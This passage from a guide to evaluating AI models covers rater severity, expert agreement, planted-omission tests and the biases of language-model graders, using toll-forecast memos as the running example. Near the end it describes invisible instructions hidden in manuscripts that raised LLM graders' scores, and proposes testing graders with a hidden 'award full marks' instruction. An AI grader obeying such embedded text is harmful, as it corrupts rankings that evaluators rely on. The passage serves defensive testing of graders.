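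Rotating the raters solves this. If each expert marks half of each model's memos, strictness and leniency affect both models equally and A leads by 0.4 again. A simple rule is that whoever marks one model's answer to a question also marks every other model's answer.

Where full rotation is impractical, a many-facet Rasch model can estimate each rater's severity and adjust for it. For neighbouring scores, such as 2 and 3,

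ln(P(3) / P(2)) = quality of the answer − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold between 2 and 3

The threshold is how hard it is to move up from one score to the next. Suppose quality is 1.0, difficulty is 0.2 and the threshold between a 2 and a 3 is 0.3. When choosing between those two scores, a rater with a severity of zero has log-odds of 0.5 of giving the 3, and so gives it about 62 per cent of the time. A rater with a severity of 1 gives it about 38 per cent of the time. The computer finds the values that best explain all the scores together. Some versions, including the one in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), use the same thresholds for every rater. Giving each rater separate thresholds also shows which raters avoid the ends of the scale.

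The method requires raters to grade some of the same memos. If one expert marks only A's memos and another only B's, no calculation can show whether low scores come from a strict expert or a weak model. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of answers to German tax-law questions, all three evaluators graded the same 20 statements, about a fifth of the total, and divided the rest between them. Each graded about 47 statements instead of 101, and their standards could be compared on the shared ones.

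Adjusting scores for how severely each rater marks can change a ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed scores that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. T5 had the highest average score of the AI models before the adjustment, but afterwards two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. The raters who marked one of those two were severe and tended to use the middle of the scale.

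Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept, and there are reasons for caution. Many summaries had only one rater. The researchers also fitted the Rasch model separately for each source because they could not estimate one model for all the sources together. Each fit has its own zero point, so comparisons between sources are less reliable.

Raters can disagree mainly for reasons other than severity. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on whether chatbot answers met particular criteria. Differences in the physicians' general severity explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation, and removing the votes of seven outliers barely changed the disagreement rate. Organisers should check how much severity varies before relying on an adjustment for it. They should also check automated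 graders, because Sachdeva (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found that these graders' severity differs systematically from people's.

### How closely experts agree

Experts agree fairly well when a question has a short, definite answer. The physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study had a mean kappa of 0.61 and raw agreement of 84 per cent. They had no joint training but could see a reference answer. When they rated each question's difficulty, for which there was no reference, alpha was only 0.21.

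The HealthBench conversations are more like requests for policy advice, and agreement on them was lower. Physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases. They judged that answers met the criteria 77 per cent of the time, so chance agreement would be about 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.65, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.36.

For long research reports, the best evidence comes from Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They had 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, compare 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports, with three experts judging each pair. Any two of them agreed 71.4 per cent of the time. With two options chosen about equally often, chance agreement is 50 per cent, so

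Fleiss' kappa = (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.43

All three experts chose the same report for 57.8 per cent of pairs, so two-to-one votes decided more than 40 per cent of the final labels. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports on each question, and the experts would probably have agreed more often if some reports had been obviously bad.

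There is little evidence from economics and finance, and it is not encouraging. *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025) had five experts rate answers about company reports, and on some qualities they agreed less than they would have by chance. In *EconCausal* (2025), three economists from different subfields had only five questions per task in common, so changing one answer could change their measured agreement considerably. For transport, even the Singapore toll study gave no agreement figure for its two experts.

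Urban planning has an older tradition of this kind of checking. Researchers judge the quality of city plans by looking for desirable features in each document. *Measuring and Reporting Intercoder Reliability in Plan Quality Evaluation Research* (2014) calls it best practice to use at least two readers and report how far they agree. Whether a plan contains a feature is probably an easier question than whether a forecast uses an assumption properly, so good agreement on plans would not guarantee good agreement on toll memos.

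### Poor measurement or professional disagreement

Low agreement can mean that the marking is unreliable because the criterion is vague, the question omits a fact the raters need, or tired raters miss things. It can also mean that competent professionals disagree. An analyst used to the OBR's methods may expect a tax forecast to include effects on the whole economy, while one used to CBO's conventions may not, and more training would only teach one of them to hide a legitimate opinion.

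Having raters mark some answers again a few weeks later, in a new order, is one way to tell whether they disagree because they are inconsistent or because they hold different views. Suppose two experts agree with each other on 70 per cent of memos. If each agrees with their own earlier verdict only 72 per cent of the time, most of the disagreement is inconsistency. If they repeat their own verdicts 95 per cent of the time, they probably hold stable but different views. Borgohain and Mariathas could not make this comparison because no HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, and they call it the highest priority for future work. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies confirmed their own diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time.

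A second way is to supply the missing information and see whether agreement improves. In HealthBench, physicians had separately labelled the conversations by type of uncertainty. Disagreement was 28.0 per cent where context was missing or the wording ambiguous, 13.4 per cent where the medical evidence was uncertain, and 13.2 per cent where there was no uncertainty. Doctors apparently found it easier to agree that a question had no settled answer than to judge a reply to an incomplete question. In a question about a toll, this suggests telling raters how full the trains are before asking whether a memo should have included crowding. Some disagreement would remain, since the labels explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

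Asking raters to mark the passage behind each verdict also helps explain disagreements. If one expert missed the sentence about train times, the disagreement comes from an oversight. If both quote the same sentence but only one considers it enough, either the criterion is unclear or they have different professional standards. When the planners on a panel consistently take one side and the modellers the other, reporting a separate average for each group is more informative than reporting a single average.

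The explanation affects what a grader can achieve. Lv and colleagues treat their experts' 71 per cent agreement as a practical upper limit for any model that predicts the majority's choice. That is correct if 43 per cent of pairs have a clear winner and votes on the others are coin tosses, because

0.43 + 0.57 / 2 = 0.71

But the experts would agree equally often if every pair had a better report and each expert picked it 82.7 per cent of the time:

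0.827² + 0.173² = 0.71

A majority of three would then pick the better report 92 per cent of the time, so a perfect grader could match 92 per cent of the labels. The share of unanimous votes would also be the same under both explanations, so three votes per pair cannot distinguish them. Collecting 15 votes per pair on a small sample could distinguish them, because votes on coin-toss pairs would usually split almost evenly, while under the other explanation the better report would usually win by about 12 to 3.

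### Raters who miss the same omission

High agreement shows that raters are consistent, but they can all be wrong in the same way. If polished writing leads every expert to overlook the same missing assumption, perhaps through the halo effect, their shared mistake counts as agreement. Philipp and colleagues told their physicians to mark an answer wrong if it sounded plausible but was incorrect, and the reference answer helped them do this. Graders of toll memos often have no comparable reference to check against.

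The most direct test is to plant omissions in memos that the organisers have verified as sound. They remove one essential element from some of the memos, smooth the text so that nothing looks missing, and rerun the calculation to confirm that the omission changes the answer. Each rater sees only one version of each memo and doesn't know how many contain a planted fault.

Suppose two pairs of experts each read 40 memos, 20 of them with a planted omission, and nobody objects to a sound memo.

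| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts object | 4 | 13 |
| Only one objects | 2 | 6 |
| Neither objects | 34 | 21 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Omissions each expert catches | 5 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Omissions at least one expert catches | 6 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The first pair has the higher kappa but misses most of the faults, so an organiser who chose raters by agreement alone would pick the wrong pair. The second pair's disagreements are also useful because, in this example, whenever only one expert objects, the objection is right.

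Real experts will sometimes object to sound memos, so the organisers need to report false alarms as well as the share of omissions caught. Someone who objects to every memo would catch all 20 omissions without distinguishing sound memos from flawed ones. The sample also has to be large enough to estimate these rates precisely. With 20 planted omissions, a catch rate of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

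None of the studies of expert agreement described above included a test like this, so their kappas cannot show how often the raters missed something important. The test can also show which kinds of fault a panel misses. The organisers could remove every reference to crowded trains from some memos. In others, they could remove the calculation but keep the sentence warning that trains may fill up. If experts catch the first kind of fault and miss the second, they are giving credit for caveats that the analysis doesn't use. The organisers can then reword the criterion and retrain the panel before the real marking begins. Writing some of the altered memos in both polished and plain versions would show how much the writing contributes to the misses.

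## Language models as graders

A panel that catches planted omissions still has to read every answer. If ten models answer 100 questions each and every answer has 20 criteria, someone has to give 20,000 verdicts. Many organisers use an automated grader for this work, a language model that scores or ranks answers. It costs far less than a panel, but its mistakes can favour one model over another, so they still need experts to check it.

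### What the grader receives and returns

The organisers send the grader the question, an answer and a scale or rubric, sometimes with a reference solution. The grader returns a score, or a verdict on each criterion, usually with reasons.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, describe a detailed version for research plans in machine learning, medicine and eight other subjects, including economics. Their grader receives the research goal, the plan, a reference solution and ten criteria, which another model extracted from a published paper on the problem. It also has seven general guidelines, such as "no overlooked flaws or weaknesses". For each criterion, the grader finds the relevant part of the plan and lists the guidelines it violates. The plan meets the criterion only if that list is empty:

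score = criteria with no violations / all criteria

Small graders were too lenient at first. When they had to list the plan's weaknesses before judging any criterion, they became stricter and their verdicts moved closer to a larger model's.

To check a grader, organisers have experts score some of the same answers independently. A common measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. For n answers without ties,

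rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

The rank correlation between the grader's scores and the experts' scores is 1 if both put the answers in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It doesn't depend on the level of the scores, so a grader that added 30 points to every answer could still get 1.

### Choosing the best of nine prompts

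The grader's instructions can change the result considerably. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents UPBench, a set of 405 planning scenarios, and tests 25 models on it, mostly small ones that anyone can download. The plan was for a language model to grade the simpler questions and a panel of five academics and practising planners to grade the harder ones. To calibrate the automated grader, the researchers tried nine versions of its prompt and compared the scores with the panel's on 60 scenarios.

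The rank correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.67, with an average of 0.54. Deng and colleagues report 0.67 as their final calibration. A different prompt had the smallest average error (0.079, against 0.097 for the chosen prompt), but its rank correlation was only 0.52. The best prompt therefore depends on whether the organisers care more about the order of the answers or the accuracy of their scores.

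The correlation of 0.67 is probably too high, because the prompt was chosen and scored on the same 60 scenarios. If nine equally good prompts, each with a true correlation of 0.54, were tested on separate samples of 60 scenarios, the best would reach about 0.66 on average and the worst about 0.39 by chance alone, which is almost exactly the range in UPBench. The nine real prompts shared one sample, which reduces the role of chance, so some of the differences between them may be genuine. A fair estimate would need scenarios that were not used to choose the prompt. Even for a prompt chosen in advance, a correlation of 0.67 on 60 scenarios has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

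Deng and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as a real difference between structured grading and professional judgment "rather than mere measurement error". They offer no test that would separate the two explanations, and noise alone could account for a good part of the gap:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of the experts' scores × reliability of the grader's scores)

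If the experts' scores had a reliability of 0.7 and the grader's 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.67 would correspond to an underlying correlation of 0.84. About half of the gap between 0.67 and a perfect correlation would then be noise. Deng and colleagues do not report how closely their five experts agreed, so readers cannot do this calculation with real figures. They call 0.67 acceptable because researchers who evaluate city plans typically reach reliabilities of 0.60 to 0.85. Those figures, however, measure agreement between trained readers, not between a panel and a grader.

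The sample also mixed easy and difficult questions. A grader could match much of the experts' ranking by giving lower scores to answers on difficult questions, even if it couldn't distinguish good from bad answers to the same question. Organisers who want to choose between models should calculate the correlation separately for each question, or check how often the grader and the experts rank two answers to the same question in the same order.

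### Questions that ask for a term

An accurate grader does not help if the question tests the wrong thing. UPBench takes the names of its five levels from Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals, and gives each level its own question format.

| Level | Typical task | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Choose the one correct statement | 89.6% |
| Understand | Choose all the correct statements | 55.3% |
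| Apply | Solve a planning problem | 76.2% |
| Analyze | Decide whether a statement is true | 81.8% |
| Evaluate | Supply a technical term | 37.9% |

One "Evaluate" question describes a city with several loosely connected centres and expects the answer "Multiple nuclei model". Deng and colleagues say this level tests practical wisdom most directly. But the question tests recall of a term, which a student could find in a glossary and an experienced planner might have forgotten. The low average is therefore weak evidence that models lack judgment.

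Question format may also explain much of the difference between levels, because random guessing gets half of the true-or-false questions right and almost none of the technical terms. Deng and colleagues report that the pattern remained after they controlled for expert-rated difficulty, but they do not mention a similar check for format. The levels are also not entirely clear. The paper gives a true-or-false statement about the growth of towns as an example of "Analyze", but its appendix lists nearly the same statement under "Apply".

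It is also unclear who graded the "Evaluate" answers. According to the paper's method, the expert panel graded them, but the appendix describes its scores of 0 or 1 for such questions as automated.

Another result may point to a fault in the scoring. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 97.5 per cent on the "Remember" questions in the American set but only 40.7 per cent in the Chinese one, where a Qwen model with half a billion parameters got 65.4 per cent. Deng and colleagues suspect that Gemini did badly because its training data was mostly English. Perhaps the scoring program instead failed to read the format of Gemini's answers, which someone could check by looking at a few of them.

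### Graders that were too generous

The largest disagreement between a model grader and experts was on an exam for judges. The Polish National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and its candidates must write a judgment on an invented case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the 2025 exam, and the official committee marked their judgments. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then marked the same texts using criteria from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis as a reference. Each table cell gives the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second.

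| Judgment written by | Legal provisions (out of 30) | Language (out of 10) | Total (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 / 28 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

With a pass mark of 50, the committee failed all three models and GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. The committee found references to articles that do not exist, irrelevant case law and a judgment dated before the appeal it decided, although even the committee had thought at first glance that the texts looked correct. GPT-4o gave nearly full marks for legal provisions every time. Its language scores for the two stronger models were within a point of the committee's.

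GPT-4o also ranked the models in almost the same order as the committee, reversing only the top two, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5 for three answers. Its totals were on average 63 points too high. They spanned only 5 points, compared with 29 for the committee's, so someone reading only the automated marks would have concluded that the three judgments were about equally good.

Three answers and one outdated grader are too small a sample to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a reference solution cannot guarantee accurate grading. In grading a toll memo, the equivalent mistake would be giving credit for an elasticity from a study that does not exist. Organisers can avoid that by having a separate program or an assistant look up every reference.

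Ganum and Atashbar (2026), economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), made a much larger comparison in *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, using more than 500 IMF country reports. Economists and several GPT models answered the same questionnaire about how well each report covers the links between the financial system and the wider economy. They gave three ratings from 1 to 4, in steps of 0.1, and answered 40 yes-or-no questions.

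For the 2024 reports, the stronger models gave the same yes-or-no answer as the economists 76 to 81 per cent of the time. Their overall rating matched the economists' exactly in at most 5 per cent of reports, which is unsurprising on such a fine scale, and was within half a point in 66 to 74 per cent. The abstract reports 71 to 75 per cent "accuracy" on ratings, but this counts only whether the model and the economists were on the same side of 3.

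That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The published figures for OpenAI's o1 imply that the economists rated about 55 per cent of the 2024 reports at 3 or above, so a grader that rated every report "high" would have been right just as often. The figures also imply that o1 gave a high rating to roughly 45 per cent of the reports that the economists rated low. Most of its mistakes were of this kind, and it rarely gave a low rating to a report that the economists rated high.

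Ganum and Atashbar suggest that the models may have given credit for the mere mention of a topic. When asked whether a report covered financial policies outside a given list, the models often answered yes because it mentioned financial technology or deposit insurance, while the economists usually wanted a substantive discussion. GPT-4o sometimes said that a report covered climate-related financial risks because it described the country as vulnerable to climate change. Newer models mostly avoided that mistake, and when they disagreed with the economists on this question, they were usually too strict. The models may also have given higher ratings because they assessed each report in isolation, while economists may compare a report with others they have read.

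The models also rated their own confidence, at 81 to 88 per cent on average, and were slightly less confident on open-ended questions, where they matched the economists less often. Organisers could have an expert check low-confidence verdicts first. When the process was repeated on 35 reports with GPT-4.1, 93 per cent of the yes-or-no answers were the same and 83 per cent of the ratings stayed on the same side of 3.

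### As good as another reviewer

A grader may be good enough if it matches one competent expert, since experts often disagree with each other. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Pro with expert reviewers on 45 working papers in economics and social science. The Unjournal, an open review platform, had paid experts, usually two per paper, to write the reviews. GPT-5 Pro received each paper with similar instructions, wrote an assessment of about 1,000 words, and then gave percentile scores on seven criteria.

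GPT-5 Pro's overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the reviewers' average. Pairs of reviewers had a correlation of only 0.43, but comparing these two figures directly would flatter the model, because averaging removes some of the reviewers' noise. With k reviewers per paper and a correlation of r between them, the adjustment is

correlation with one reviewer = correlation with the average × √((1 + (k − 1) × r) / k)

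With 1.9 reviewers per paper, this gives 0.52 × √(1.39 / 1.9) = 0.44. So GPT-5 Pro agreed with a reviewer about as well as another reviewer did, and it cost a few dollars per paper. The sample is small, and the 95 per cent interval for agreement between reviewers runs from 0.13 to 0.66.

Ordinary correlation, which reflects the size of differences as well as the order, is less favourable to GPT-5 Pro. It was 0.57 between reviewers but only 0.34 between the model and their average, even without the adjustment. When reviewers thought a paper was excellent or poor, the model usually gave it a score nearer the middle, which is probably part of the reason. It also scored papers 6.4 points higher on average than the reviewers did. A city looking for the one unusable toll memo in a pile might therefore get less help from this grader than the rank correlation suggests.

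GPT-5 Pro was 9.6 points more generous than the reviewers on logic and communication and 17 points harsher on open science, which includes sharing data and code. Reviewers did not agree with each other on open science at all, so the model's low correlation there is weak evidence about its ability. But the 17-point difference would matter if open science counted towards a pass mark.

Klotzbücher and colleagues also looked at criticisms, which are more useful than scores for finding omissions. GPT-5.2 Pro listed the main problems in 14 papers, and the researchers compared its lists with the experts' concerns. It raised nearly everything the experts had on some papers but missed important points on others. However, GPT-5.2 Pro also decided which of its own criticisms matched the experts'. People had only started to check those matches, with similar results so far.

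### Graders that make the same mistakes

The research-plan study shows that model graders can also be stricter than experts. Groups of three machine-learning experts decided whether plans met the criteria for 100 research goals. When most of the experts said that a plan failed a criterion, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet each agreed 89 to 98 per cent of the time. When the experts said that it met the criterion, the models agreed only 22 to 49 per cent of the time. The instructions probably explain part of this gap, because the models had to reject a criterion for any violation of the guidelines, while the experts tended to accept it if the plan addressed it at all. A strict grader may be right to refuse credit for a caveat that an answer mentions but never uses, so organisers should read some of the disputed cases before deciding whether to correct the models' grades or the experts'.

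The three models did not agree closely with each other either. Their kappa on whether plans met the criteria was 0.37 to 0.42. Among the more specific judgments, kappa was highest, around 0.6, for whether a plan covered everything the criterion required, and below 0.35 for whether it had overlooked flaws. Someone grading toll memos would have the most trouble judging whether a memo has overlooked flaws.

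Organisers often use several graders and take a majority vote, which removes errors only if the graders make different ones. The figures from Goel and colleagues allow a rough test. On plans from the model they had trained, the three graders wrongly credited 3.8, 10.8 and 5.0 per cent of the criteria that the experts considered unmet. If their errors were independent, at least two of the three would be wrong together about

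0.038 × 0.108 + 0.038 × 0.050 + 0.108 × 0.050 − 2 × (0.038 × 0.108 × 0.050) = 1.1 per cent

of the time. In fact the majority was wrong on 3.2 per cent. On the untrained model's plans, the same calculation predicts 0.5 per cent, and the actual figure was 2.3 per cent. These percentages represent only about ten criteria in total, where independent errors would have produced about three. Some may also be mistakes by the experts. But both comparisons suggest that the graders tended to go wrong in the same places.

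Majority voting also cannot correct a bias that most graders share. Each of the three models rejected more than half of the criteria that the experts considered met, and so did their majority vote. When the models instead chose between two plans, their majority vote matched the experts' preference 69 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for GPT-5 alone. Graders therefore still need to be compared with experts, even when they agree with each other.

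### Order, length and family

Judging each pair in both orders also shows how strongly position affects a grader. Suppose the grader prefers memo A to memo B in 70 of 100 pairs when A comes first, but in only 50 when A comes second. A's average win rate is 60 per cent, and the effect of order is 20 percentage points. In at least 20 of the pairs, changing the order changed the winner.

Graders may favour long answers too. In the Polish exam, Claude wrote the longest judgment, at more than 3,500 words. GPT-4o ranked it first and the committee ranked it second. One difference in ranking is weak evidence, but Karp and colleagues also cite surveys in which automated graders favoured wordy answers. In early experiments, Goel and colleagues found that training a model on rubric scores made its plans much longer, so they limited the plans to 750 words.

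A grader may also favour models from its own company. To test this, organisers can compare its preferences with those of experts:

own-family preference = own model's lead according to the grader − own model's lead according to experts

In the Polish exam, the committee scored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 seven points above Claude, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored it two points below. GPT-4o was therefore nine points less favourable to GPT-4.1, relative to Claude, than the committee was. This shows no sign of bias towards models from the same family, though the comparison involves only two texts. In the research-plan study, GPT-5 was both a grader and the best contestant, and it still came out ahead on the general guidelines when Goel and colleagues excluded its own judgements. Using a grader from another company, as the Zurich tournament did, is a sensible precaution, but it would not remove a general preference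 for text written by language models, which Karp and colleagues also mention as a known bias.

### Missing content and planted errors

Omitting crowded trains leaves no wrong sentence for a grader to notice. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a simpler version of this problem. They gave models an original text and a copy with parts removed, and asked what was missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, scored 69.6 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed gaps and false reports.

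Grading toll memos is harder because the grader has no complete original to compare them with. A rubric criterion about crowding partly makes up for this by directing the grader to that issue.

Wrong statements are easier to see in principle, but graders miss many of those too. For *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues had language models insert errors into research papers. Each error undermined one of the paper's main claims. They tested five leading models on the resulting 713 cases. GPT-5 did best, but it identified the inserted error in only 39.1 per cent of cases, even when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper.

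Both tests used models from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. Organisers can test a current grader the same way they would test a panel, by giving it altered copies of a memo that experts have already verified.

| Change | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Swap the order of two memos | The same memo wins |
| Add a paragraph that repeats an earlier point | The score does not rise |
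| Copy another model's headings and bullet points | The score stays the same |
| Remove the crowding calculation but keep the warning | The memo loses the points for crowding |
| Hide an instruction to award full marks | The score stays the same |

The last change tests a weakness shown in an experiment that Klotzbücher and colleagues cite, in which invisible instructions in manuscripts raised the scores that language models gave them. Converting every answer to plain text makes such instructions visible, and a program can then search for them.

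A person who has seen the complete memo will remember the trains when reading the damaged one, but a language model can grade each version in a separate session. Organisers can therefore test the same model on hundreds of pairs.

### When one model gets more false credit

If a grader made the same mistakes with every model, the ranking would usually survive. The greater danger is a grader that is more generous to fluent answers. Suppose two models each truly meet 40 per cent of the criteria on a set of toll questions, and the grader recognises 95 per cent of the criteria they meet. It also wrongly credits some unmet criteria, 40 per cent of them for the fluent model and 15 per cent for the plain one. Then

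automated score = (share met × recognition rate) + (share unmet × false-credit rate)

fluent model: 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 62 per cent

plain model: 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 47 per cent

The fluent model scores 15 points higher, although the two models are equally good. A false-credit rate of 40 per cent is plausible, given that o1 gave high ratings to about 45 per cent of the country reports that economists rated low.

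If the organisers know the two rates, they can reverse the calculation:

true share = (automated score − false-credit rate) / (recognition rate − false-credit rate)

For the fluent model this gives (0.62 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 40 per cent, and for the plain model (0.47 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) = 40 per cent.

The rates have to come from each model's own answers. If the organisers pooled both models' answers and used the average false-credit rate of 27.5 per cent, the formula would give the fluent model 51 per cent and the plain one 29 per cent. The fluent model's false lead would grow from 15 points to 22, and the correction would make it look more trustworthy.

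Experts can supply what is needed by scoring a random sample of each model's answers, without seeing the grader's verdicts. With a random sample, there is also a simpler correction that does not require separate rates:

corrected score = automated score on all answers − (automated score on the sample − expert score on the sample)

Suppose the grader gives the fluent model 62 per cent on all its answers. On the sample that experts also scored, the grader gives 64 per cent and the experts give 41. The grader's score on the sample is 23 points too high, so the corrected score for all the answers is 39 per cent.

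This correction also shows how much the automated grader contributes. Suppose the experts judge 200 independent criteria per model and the grader judges many thousands. For the plain model, the corrected score has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the experts' scores alone. Experts alone would need to give more than twice as many verdicts to match that precision. For the fluent model, the standard error falls only to 3.3 points, because the grader is wrong so often that its extra verdicts add almost no precision. Verdicts on the same answer are usually related, so the organisers would need a larger sample than these figures suggest.

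When expert time is limited, experts should spend most of it checking criteria that the grader has credited. In this example, 24 of every 62 credits for the fluent model (39 per cent) are false, while only about 5 per cent of the refusals to give credit are wrong. The experts should still check some refusals, and the calculation must then weight each verdict to account for its chance of being sampled.

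The correction applies only to the models, questions and grader in the sample. A new version of the fluent model may write differently, and a new version of the grader may give less credit for fluency, so either change requires a new sample. The corrected score will also include any mistakes the experts make.
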